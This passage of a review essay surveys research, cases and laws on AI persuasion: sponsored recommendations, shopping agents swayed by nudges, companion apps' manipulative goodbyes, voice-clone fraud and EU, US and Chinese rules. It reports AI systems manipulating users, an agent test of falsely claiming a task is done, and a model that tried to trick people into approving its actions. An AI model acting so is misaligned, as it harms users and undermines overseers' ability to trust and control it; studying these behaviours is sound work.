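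The comparison with models instructed to persuade may be more useful to auditors. Those models invited users to reflect in under 4% of replies, down from about 21% without the instructions. A sudden drop in such invitations might be a better sign of a hidden aim than persuasive language, which is nearly universal.

Research with people suggests that a model's persuasion can matter even when nobody has asked for it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants in which models argued harder instead of reconsidering when their analyses were challenged. No advertiser had to ask for either behaviour,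 but both could benefit one, for instance if an assistant defends a poor recommendation whenever its user objects.

### Agents that buy

When an agent chooses on its own, a shop can try to influence the agent instead of the user. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) tested leading language models on a decision task adapted from one designed for people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* that the models responded much more strongly than people do to small changes in how options were presented. A biased shop page could therefore lead an honest assistant to make a biased purchase.

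*CAVEAT* (2026) puts shopping agents in simulated marketplaces built to create this conflict. Each marketplace favours a random set of products that never includes the best one for the user, and it promotes them through ranking, pricing and other methods that human shoppers already encounter. This avoids a limitation of the book experiment, where a sponsored title could also be the best match. But the benchmark has no human participants, so it cannot show whether users would notice a bad choice before paying.

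An agent's actions leave a record that evaluators can check. In one task from *AgentDecept* (2026), the user asks an agent to remove every item rated below 4.2 from a shopping cart, and the cart contains a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. An evaluator can see whether the umbrella is still there and whether the agent claimed to have finished, which is simpler than judging whether an assistant described five novels with equal enthusiasm.

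### The experiment that is missing

The book and savings experiments are good evidence about assistants that people consult once, in writing, about a choice they already want to make, but weaker evidence about assistants that start the conversation. In the eight-week political trial, unrequested covert remarks had almost no effect. An unprompted offer of travel insurance falls between those remarks and a requested recommendation, but nobody has measured its effect.

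*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing such contact over time. For a month, 22 adults exchanged messages with an AI companion that started conversations and had undisclosed goals, such as exploring a subject in depth. Some participants felt pushed when it persisted. When the researchers revealed the goals, some felt more in control and others were disenchanted. The companion had nothing to sell, and the study did not measure persuasion.

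Speech would probably change how an assistant steers users. The 67 extra words that models gave each sponsored book would take about half a minute to say, and a spoken assistant cannot show five covers side by side, so it might name only one or two books. It would then be less able to disparage the alternatives but much more able to omit them. The book experiment largely prevented such omissions by fixing the share of sponsored titles on display.

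The missing experiment would give people an assistant for several weeks and let them buy real things through it. As in the book experiment, the software would randomly choose which products to treat as sponsored, without telling users, so that the researchers could compare how often people bought those products with the rate expected by chance. The researchers would also randomly decide whether each person's assistant spoke or wrote, whether it could start conversations, and whether it could complete purchases or only recommend them. Some of the choices should include a clearly better option, as with the savings plans, so that the researchers could also measure how much money people lost.

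Such a trial would be large but feasible. If the concealed text version again led 41% of people to a sponsored product, detecting a rise to 46% with voice would take about

7.84 × (0.41 × 0.59 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,540 people

with a voice and as many without one, where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for an 80% chance of detection. The same 3,080 people could serve for all three comparisons, because each person's assistant would have or lack each feature independently. Testing whether the features strengthen one another would take more. The researchers would also need to record how often people reviewed a purchase before approving it, since a month of good recommendations might lead them to stop checking.

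## Platform records, surveys and reported cases

Nobody has run that shopping trial, but many millions of people already talk to assistants and companions outside experiments. Companies store the conversations, survey firms question the users, and police collect complaints from fraud victims. These sources cover people with real attachments and money at stake, often over longer periods than researchers can pay for. They can also indicate how often something happens, which an experiment cannot do if the researchers made it happen.

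Platform records, surveys and reported cases lack random assignment and are incomplete. Companies choose which analyses to publish, many users drop out before the next survey, and fraud victims cannot report that a voice was synthetic if they never realise it.

Evidence about impersonation also needs to stay separate from evidence about assistants. A cloned voice works by making the victim believe a relative or boss is speaking, whereas the user of a companion app knows the speaker is an AI. Readers therefore cannot infer from a successful fraud with a clone that a talking assistant can sell insurance, or from a user's attachment to a companion that a clone would fool that user.

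### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

The largest published record comes from OpenAI. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use. To protect privacy, a language model rather than a person checked the conversations for up to 25 signs, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user "honey". OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives a figure of nearly 40 million interactions, but that seems to refer to the roughly 36 million separate checks the model made.

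In a preliminary comparison of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in written ones. These users chose whether to speak or type. In the four-week randomised trial with MIT, where the researchers assigned the mode, the assistant's replies showed emotional signs more often in text than in either voice mode. Much of the gap on the platform therefore probably reflects who uses voice, and for what. Conversation length may also contribute, because a single emotional message was enough to flag a whole conversation.

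ChatGPT had two voice modes at the time. In the cascade mode, the language model received only a transcript, while in Advanced Voice Mode it processed the audio directly. Conversations in the cascade mode showed slightly more signs of emotion. Phang and colleagues suggest this was because users were not yet used to the newer mode, but the result at least shows that people will talk about their feelings to a system that cannot detect their tone of voice.

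The researchers then followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for three months. Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 most active users on a given day joined the group and stayed in it. The main analysis covers the roughly 6,000 of them who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most users showed most of the signs rarely or never, typically in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

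Averages hide a pattern like this. Suppose that nine users in ten show a sign in 1% of their conversations and the tenth shows it in 40%. The average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%,

which describes nobody in the group. A trial that recruits ordinary users will include few people like the tenth user, so it could miss an effect that occurs only among them. They may still be numerous. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users when the paper appeared, and 0.1% of that number is 400,000.

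Over the three months, emotional use stayed flat or declined for most users, but a small group showed signs of it more and more often. The records can't show whether ChatGPT or something in the users' lives, such as a bereavement, caused those increases.

A survey of 4,076 users, some heavy and some chosen at random, found only small differences between the two groups. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of each group saw it as a friend. Among the about 400 respondents with enough English conversations to analyse, those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more signs of emotion in their conversations, which gives some reason to trust the automated checks.

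OpenAI was studying its own product, and its data predate the full-duplex voice of 2026. The analysis also did not cover whether ChatGPT had changed what these users believed or bought. It is most useful for deciding whom to study next, since a trial of attachment and persuasion would need to deliberately recruit from the top tenth.

### Companion apps and the moment of leaving

Independent researchers can test a product without the company's help by posing as customers. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did this with six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, to see what the apps do when a user says goodbye. At the time, all except the wellness app Flourish sold paid extras, and three carried advertising, so longer conversations could mean more revenue.

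The researchers collected 200 replies from each app to farewell messages. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the farewell came from a prepared list, although the abstract calls these farewells real. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
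| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average of the first five apps. With Flourish, which the researchers included as a contrast, the average is 31.2%. The figure also depends on what counts as manipulation. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), which a friend might say innocently. Without that category, the five-app average would still be at least a quarter.

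Most conversations never reach this point, because people often close an app without a word. In three other sets of conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them. If those rates hold for the five apps, users would meet a manipulative farewell in roughly

0.115 × 0.374 ≈ 4% to 0.232 × 0.374 ≈ 9%

of conversations. The rate would be higher for the most engaged users, who said goodbye in more than half of their longest conversations.

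De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a farewell, and the software randomly chose one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for extra minutes but did not mention it beforehand.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Extra time | Extra messages |
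|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Saying there is one more thing to tell | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-playing physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Saying it is too soon to leave | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

(Some replies in the apps fell into more than one category, and the experiment left out a rare sixth tactic, ignoring the farewell.)

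Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The increase of "up to 14×" reported in the abstract sounds larger than it is because people who received a friendly goodbye sent almost no further messages. The strongest tactic kept people about six times as long as a friendly goodbye. Given the mix of tactics the apps actually use, a manipulative farewell would keep people about 40 seconds longer on average.

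The researchers' analysis pointed to curiosity, rather than enjoyment, as the reason people stayed when Jessie hinted at having more to say, and to anger when the replies were more controlling. Those controlling replies prompted short retorts. Guilt had no detectable effect, although 15 minutes with a chatbot may be too short to produce it. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. After the chatbot pretended to grab one person by the arm, that person offered to talk again after eight that evening.

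This fits the definition of manipulation as exploiting a weakness, in this case good manners or curiosity. But the friendly goodbye ends the conversation, while the other replies give the user something to answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, might also have kept people talking. Without comparing the replies to such a question, it's impossible to tell how much of the effect comes from emotional pressure.

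The tactic that kept people longest was among the less common ones in the apps, which is evidence that companies had not tuned these replies for maximum effect. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so the researchers conclude that they are part of the apps' default behaviour. That behaviour could still come from a company's instructions, a character that another user wrote, or a language model imitating fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. In each case, the provider profits from the extra time and can test for the behaviour as the researchers did.

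In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the AI sounded needy or coercive. A company that learned from these results might drop the pleading and keep the hint that the AI has one more thing to say, which held people longest and annoyed them least.

### Surveys of companion users

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of *Character.AI* and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it more intensively at first tended later to use it more intensively, rely on it more for company and tell it more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

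The paper's subtitle says that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being", but the associations are very small. How much people used the chatbot at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. The link was indirect. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives

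−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

These figures are standardised, so someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a difference far too small to notice in one person.

It is also unclear whether chatbot use or time with other people changed first, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at follow-up, at the same time as chatbot use. People may have seen less of their friends because they were talking to a chatbot, or may have turned to the chatbot after friends moved away. The 439 people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, and had lower well-being, than those who did not return. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for anything they had not measured.

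*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. It found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as deferring important judgments to the AI, in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm in 10.5%, or 12 conversations. Many of the conversations were long and one message was enough to count, so the first figure is less alarming than it looks. Only 9.8% of the users' messages contained such a sign. People who agree to donate their conversations may also differ from those who refuse.

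Gallup's 2026 survey covered a much broader population, about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) puts the number at more than 16,000, while Век puts it at 15,925. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those with AI companions must have human friends too.

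Young people rated these AI relationships very differently from country to country. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI friend called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common. Given this variation, results from British or American participants may not apply elsewhere.

The figure on advice may matter more for persuasion than the figure on companionship. Someone who asks for advice is inviting the AI to influence a decision, and young people ask AI for advice about twice as often as they use it for company. The survey did not establish how often they follow the advice or whether it is good.

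### Loneliness as cause and effect

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, but said it could not determine why. Loneliness could have led to the AI use or resulted from it, or something else could have caused both. For example, a young person who stays home because a parent is ill may see fewer people and talk more to an assistant.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A lonely person might start talking to a chatbot, see friends less often as a result, become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. Repeated surveys, unlike a single survey, can show whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use and whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people over 12 months and found links in both directions. The researchers also tracked major life events, which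 helps rule out some outside causes but not all.

Randomly assigning people to stop using AI gives firmer evidence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly more than the shorter one (by 0.10, p = 0.03). It also led participants to see more people in person and spend more time socialising. The MIT trial could not make this comparison because all its participants used a chatbot.

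The result is surprising because most of these people did not use ChatGPT for company; about 84% said they used it mainly for productivity. Their written answers suggest that, without AI, they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT. An assistant might therefore reduce human contact just by helping with such tasks.

However, the evidence for an effect on loneliness is not strong. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and those who expected to feel more sociable may have said they did. The difference was also larger two weeks after people had gone back to AI (0.16) than during the break, which could be due to new habits or to chance. And participants gave up a general assistant, so the trial does not show what would happen to someone who gave up an AI companion.

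None of these studies measured persuasion. Loneliness is still relevant to it, because a person who sees fewer friends has fewer people to ask whether an assistant's recommendation makes sense.

### Fraud with a trusted voice or face

Impersonation has produced the clearest individual cases of financial harm. In February 2025, the Italian businessman Massimo Moratti sent almost €1 million to fraudsters after a call from someone who sounded like Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister. Moratti believed the money would help free kidnapped journalists. Police later found the money in a Dutch bank account and froze it.

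A year earlier, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video conference with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them synthetic. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message, but seeing familiar faces removed the doubt. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the footage in advance. If so, the faces were not responding to the employee, and the fraud worked without the feedback loop that Rosenberg describes.

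In both cases, the victim obeyed because the voice or face seemed to prove who was asking. Listeners in the laboratory can barely tell cloned voices from recordings of real ones, which helps to explain such losses. This finding does not suggest that people would have sent the money to an assistant that introduced itself as an AI.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public. Its figures for 2025 were the first to include losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

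| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | Losses |
|---|---|
| All internet crime | Nearly $21 billion |
| All investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| All AI-related fraud | $893 million |
| AI-related investment fraud | $632 million |
| AI-related fraud on businesses through fake emails and cloned voices | Over $30 million |
| Cloned voices of relatives in distress | Over $5 million |

AI-related fraud accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of all losses, across 22,364 complaints averaging roughly $40,000 each. Calls that imitate a relative's voice are the best-known example, but calls of this type made up less than 1% of the AI total, based on figures in SecureWorld's *FBI*, a news report on the statistics. About 71% of the total came from investment fraud, in which criminals may use AI to write messages or invent profiles without any synthetic voice or video. The total is therefore a poor measure of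 what voice and video add.

The true losses could be much higher. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the FBI's warning that its AI figures may be too low, and interprets the small AI share of investment fraud as a sign that most victims fail to recognise AI. The share could be small for that reason, or because most investment fraud still doesn't use AI. Some victims may also mistake a skilled human mimic on a call for AI. Complaints alone are not enough to determine how often victims make either mistake.

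Such deception may also come from the model itself rather than from criminals. Eastern Eye reports that in a July 2026 security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model tried to trick people into approving its actions although nobody had told it to.

### Political calls and texts from AI

In some political campaigns, voters can know that an AI is trying to persuade them. In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using an AI caller named Ashley to phone voters. Ashley told them that it was an AI, and its makers had deliberately given it a robotic voice. Daniels lost the primary the following spring, but her defeat does not show whether the calls helped, because many other things affect an election and nobody had randomly chosen which voters to call.

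The use of AI agents to phone voters and persuade them does not seem to have spread quickly. In April 2026, a Republican operative still described it as on the horizon, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The use of AI in text messaging was further along. Deseret News (2026) reports that a group supporting Chris Taylor, a candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, hired Convos to text more than a million voters. Recipients could ask a chatbot about the campaign, and more than 10,000 conversations followed in under three weeks.

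That is about one conversation for every hundred voters contacted. A second company had a similar rate. According to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, one of its partners said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. The partner also said 5% to 10% of people respond, so many replies presumably do not lead to a conversation. These are the companies' own figures, and both have a reason to make their product sound popular.

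Taylor won by a large margin, so the texts are unlikely to have decided the result. Even if one conversation in ten had changed a vote, only about 1,000 votes would have changed across the state. The numbers support Simon's view that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and suggest that disclosed AI outreach has so far had little chance to change elections.

A companion app's provider that wanted to influence votes would not need to send mass texts to find people willing to talk, because it already has its users' attention. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, 11% of 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes said that it had helped them explore who or what to vote for. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that conversations with Claude very rarely include a request for a voting recommendation. A person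 may have hundreds of conversations a year and ask about an election in only one, and exploring a choice is broader than asking for a recommendation.

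## Legal safeguards

Most rules about persuasion predate chatbots and cover human sellers, advertisements and recorded phone calls. Since 2025, rules made for AI have come into force in the European Union, California, New York and China. These AI rules differ in what a regulator must prove and in whether they protect adults as well as children.

### Bans on manipulation

The broadest ban, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, has applied since February 2025. A regulator must show three things. First, the AI system uses a subliminal technique, meaning one that people cannot consciously perceive, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one. Second, the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Third, the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

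The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or the effect, so a company cannot escape it just by showing that it meant no harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, extend the ban to manipulative techniques that a model learned in training without anyone intending it. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its assessment depends on how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people affected are.

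Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The ban again applies only if the system distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. Fines under either provision can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and introduced new prohibited practices. These involve sexual images of children and of people who have not consented, and do not concern persuasion.

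Suppose a man pays €20 a month for a voice companion. When he asks to cancel, its voice cracks and it says it is frightened and will cease to exist if he leaves. He keeps paying for another year.

The technique is the easiest element to show. The companion's claim that it will cease to exist is false, and its cracking voice serves mainly to make him feel guilty. A companion that truthfully told him he would lose his stored conversations would probably be legal.

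Proving distortion takes more evidence, because the customer might have stayed anyway. A regulator could ask for the company's own tests. If 10% of people who start to cancel change their minds after a plain confirmation screen, and 25% do after the plea, about 15 in every 100 stayed because of the plea. That would support the case, although it would not identify those customers.

The case would probably fail on harm, because €20 a month comes to €240 a year, which few regulators would call significant. The answer could change if he was in debt, or if the plea was part of a pattern that led him to give up friends or medical treatment. Article 5(1)(b) might help a very old customer or one disabled by depression, but it does not list loneliness, and the regulator would still have to show significant harm.

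An older EU consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, may fit the case better. It bans aggressive selling that uses undue influence to change a typical consumer's decision, and it sets no threshold of harm. It also forbids traders outright from telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood depends on a purchase. Although software has no livelihood, the AI companion's plea is much the same tactic.

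### Duties to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design conversational systems so that people learn by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake, which can include a voice clone, must disclose that it is artificial.

Article 50 also requires companies that use a system to infer emotions from people's faces or voices to tell those people, which is relevant to Rosenberg's feedback loop. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, so this duty doesn't cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words.

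These duties started on schedule on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The omnibus delayed only the duty to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. This delay applied only to systems already on the market, which had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the delay did not cover the requirement that chatbots identify themselves. All of Article 50 now applies. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

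An assistant can meet all these duties without revealing whose interests it serves. For example, it could say that it is an AI and recommend a travel insurance policy without disclosing its commission. EU consumer law partly fills this gap by banning undisclosed payment for a higher ranking in search results. It is less clear whether this ban covers a single spoken recommendation.

In the United States, the main rule on AI voices concerns phone calls. In February 2024, shortly after a clone of President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers generally need consent before using such a voice to call a mobile phone, and written consent if they are selling something. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per violation, or up to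 $1,500 if it was wilful.

A call that uses an AI voice must begin by naming whoever is responsible for it. In August 2024, the FCC proposed that callers should also say when a voice is AI-generated. Political calls to mobile phones need consent too, which may partly explain why campaigns have taken up AI texting faster than AI calling. The Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so a court could still rule that AI voices are not "artificial" under the act, although the word describes them well. These rules do not cover conversations that a person starts in an app.

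### Rules for companions

California and New York each have two laws on AI companions, a general one from 2025 and a stricter one for under-18s that their governors signed in autumn 2026. China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction by text, image, voice or video.

| | California | New York | China |
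|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Notice if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; for known minors, also every three hours until the new law replaces this | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For everyone, notice that it is an AI and a reminder after every two hours of continuous use |
| Crisis response | Referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services | Intervention, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
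| Minors | From July 2027, memory and notifications off by default; one hour a session and two a day | From January 2027, twelve banned kinds of feature | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other companions under 14 |
| Dependence | Minors only: measures against encouraging emotional reliance | Minors only: no simulated relationships or emotional appeals | Everyone: no inducing dependence that damages real relationships |
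| Enforcement | Private lawsuits; public prosecutors under the new law | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day, or $25,000 a violation under the new law | Orders to suspend a service; fines of up to 200,000 yuan |

Timed reminders work better for very long sessions than for daily habits. Someone who talks with a companion for 40 minutes every evening never reaches the two- or three-hour mark that triggers a reminder. Under New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), that person would still get a notice at the start of the day's first conversation. Accounts differ on who gets China's two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as applying to users who show signs of dependence. In the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), it applies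 to any continuous use, and users who seem dependent must get a separate, prominent notice.

China's crisis duty also covers users who face a serious financial loss, which could include someone describing a romance scam as it happens. To meet this duty, a provider has to monitor conversations for signs of trouble and keep an emergency contact on file for the user.

California's new Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is less strict, because it lets the operator instead connect the child directly to a crisis line if the threat is credible and imminent.

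Adam's Law also deletes the three-hour reminder for minors that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) introduced. New California laws usually take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027, so the state may require no periodic reminders for children for six months. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must then either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. Some adults may therefore have their sessions limited to an hour.

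New York's new law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI that gives continuing, adaptive responses in writing or sound, except narrow tools such as customer-service bots that cannot discuss other subjects. The law therefore seems to cover a general assistant like ChatGPT when a minor uses it. In that case, the assistant must not claim human emotions, offer personal opinions, flatter the user or ask unprompted about the user's feelings.

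The penalties are hard to compare. China's largest fine is about $30,000, an amount that fines under New York's 2025 law would reach in two days, but a Chinese regulator can also order a provider to stop the service. In California, people injured by violations of SB 243 can claim at least $1,000 for each one, so 10,000 successful claimants would cost a company at least $10 million. States can also use general consumer law. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

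The man whose AI companion begged him to stay would have the clearest protection in China, where a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. That article concerns leaving a session and may not cover cancelling a subscription, but another bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. If he were 17 and lived in New York, the plea would be illegal from January as an emotional appeal, even without proof of harm. As an adult in New York or California, he would have to rely on general consumer law, because neither state's companion rules forbid pleading with adults.

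*Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (2026), by Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, compares China's draft with the 2025 American laws. According to Xin, the United States leaves relationships with AI to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. This contrast still holds for adults, but the two new American laws also regulate children's relationships with AI, in some respects more closely than China does.

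Companion chatbot laws mainly address attachment, but the strongest experimental evidence of influence comes from the sponsored-book experiment, in which people took commercial advice from a chatbot they had no attachment to. China's measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that offer no continuing emotional interaction, and SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity. An adult's shopping assistant could therefore steer purchases without breaking any companion law.

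### Duties on model developers

The AI Act also regulates the companies that make the underlying models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can show they have done so. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always consider, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

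The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines the risk of manipulation as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. It singles out multi-turn conversations and cases where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. Signatories have to test for the risk, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, and report to the Commission's AI Office. DeepMind's tests, which separately measure the efficacy of manipulation and a model's propensity for it, are the kind of test signatories need.

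The definition fits a covert political campaign better than an AI companion that pleads with a user for €20, unless the company uses the same plea on millions of people. The duties also depend on a model's scale, because the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The *Science* experiments with a small open-source model suggest that a persuasive system could fall below that threshold.

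OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements for any such model it offers in the EU, but has to prove its compliance another way. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

### Proposals that are not yet law

Rosenberg called for a ban or very strict limits on interactive conversational advertising in a VentureBeat article the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He sees such advertising as a first step towards conversational propaganda. A narrower rule would allow advertisements but forbid an assistant to adapt a sponsor's pitch to the user's reactions. For example, the travel assistant could show a labelled insurance offer but could not switch to an argument about the parent's scan when the user's voice hardened.

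The rule would have to depend on whose goal the adaptation serves, because an assistant that hears confusion and explains a policy more simply is also adapting. Adam's Law makes a similar distinction for children. It bans using personal information from the chat to target advertising at a child, but allows labelled advertisements based on interest in a product that the child expressed in that session.

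So far, little evidence supports specific legal limits on reactions to tone and expression, because no experiment has isolated their effect. The case against hidden sponsorship is stronger. A ban on all conversational advertising would address both, but could end free services that depend on advertising.

A duty of loyalty would regulate the agent's choices instead of its technique. The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed such a duty for companies that people trust with their data. It would forbid the companies to use data or design products against those people's interests. An insurance agent bound by this duty could not show a customer only three of 30 policies because those three paid commission. The duty would therefore cover omissions, which a ban on false statements does not.

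Lina Khan and David Pozen, also law professors, criticised a related proposal, arguing that a company whose income depends on exploiting users' attention cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Supporters could answer that this conflict is why the duty is needed. A weaker version of the duty would allow commissions if the user knew about them and agreed. The savings-plan experiment counts against that version, because disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference.

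### Objections and replies

American companies could argue that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. The courts have not settled the question. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. An executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free-speech grounds, and threatened to withhold funds from states with onerous rules, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. Unlike an act of Congress, the order cannot override state laws.

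Some chatbot laws are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges than others. American courts generally give governments more room to require factual notices and punish deceptive selling than to ban opinions. SB 243's required notice that a chatbot is not human should therefore be easier to defend than New York's ban on personal opinions, which might prevent a chatbot from telling a 16-year-old which of two novels it prefers.

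Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that the same law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a teenager writes "I failed my exam", a chatbot that asks how they feel may break the ban on unsolicited questions about emotions. The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify such cases, and California's ban on praise "disproportionate to the context" at least supplies a standard. The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin make a similar complaint about their own country's rules in *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026), arguing that the key definitions need work and that the measures do not make clear which companies they apply to.

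Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, point out that specific rules become outdated quickly, while regulators apply broad principles inconsistently. They also note that harm from these systems tends to build up over a long relationship, whereas most risk assessments happen before release or at fixed intervals. They propose that regulators judge products by their observed effects on users' behaviour and wellbeing. The proposal came from a workshop with 13 specialists, few of whom build AI products, and regulators would need data that companies hold to carry it out.

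A law that required regulators to prove significant psychological harm would also be hard to enforce. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI would give them little evidence, because it found more attachment but no detectable effect on wellbeing. New York bans features whether or not they hurt anyone, which makes its law easier to enforce but also allows penalties for a harmless compliment. That tradeoff is easier to justify for children than for adults, who may want a warm companion and know that it is an AI.

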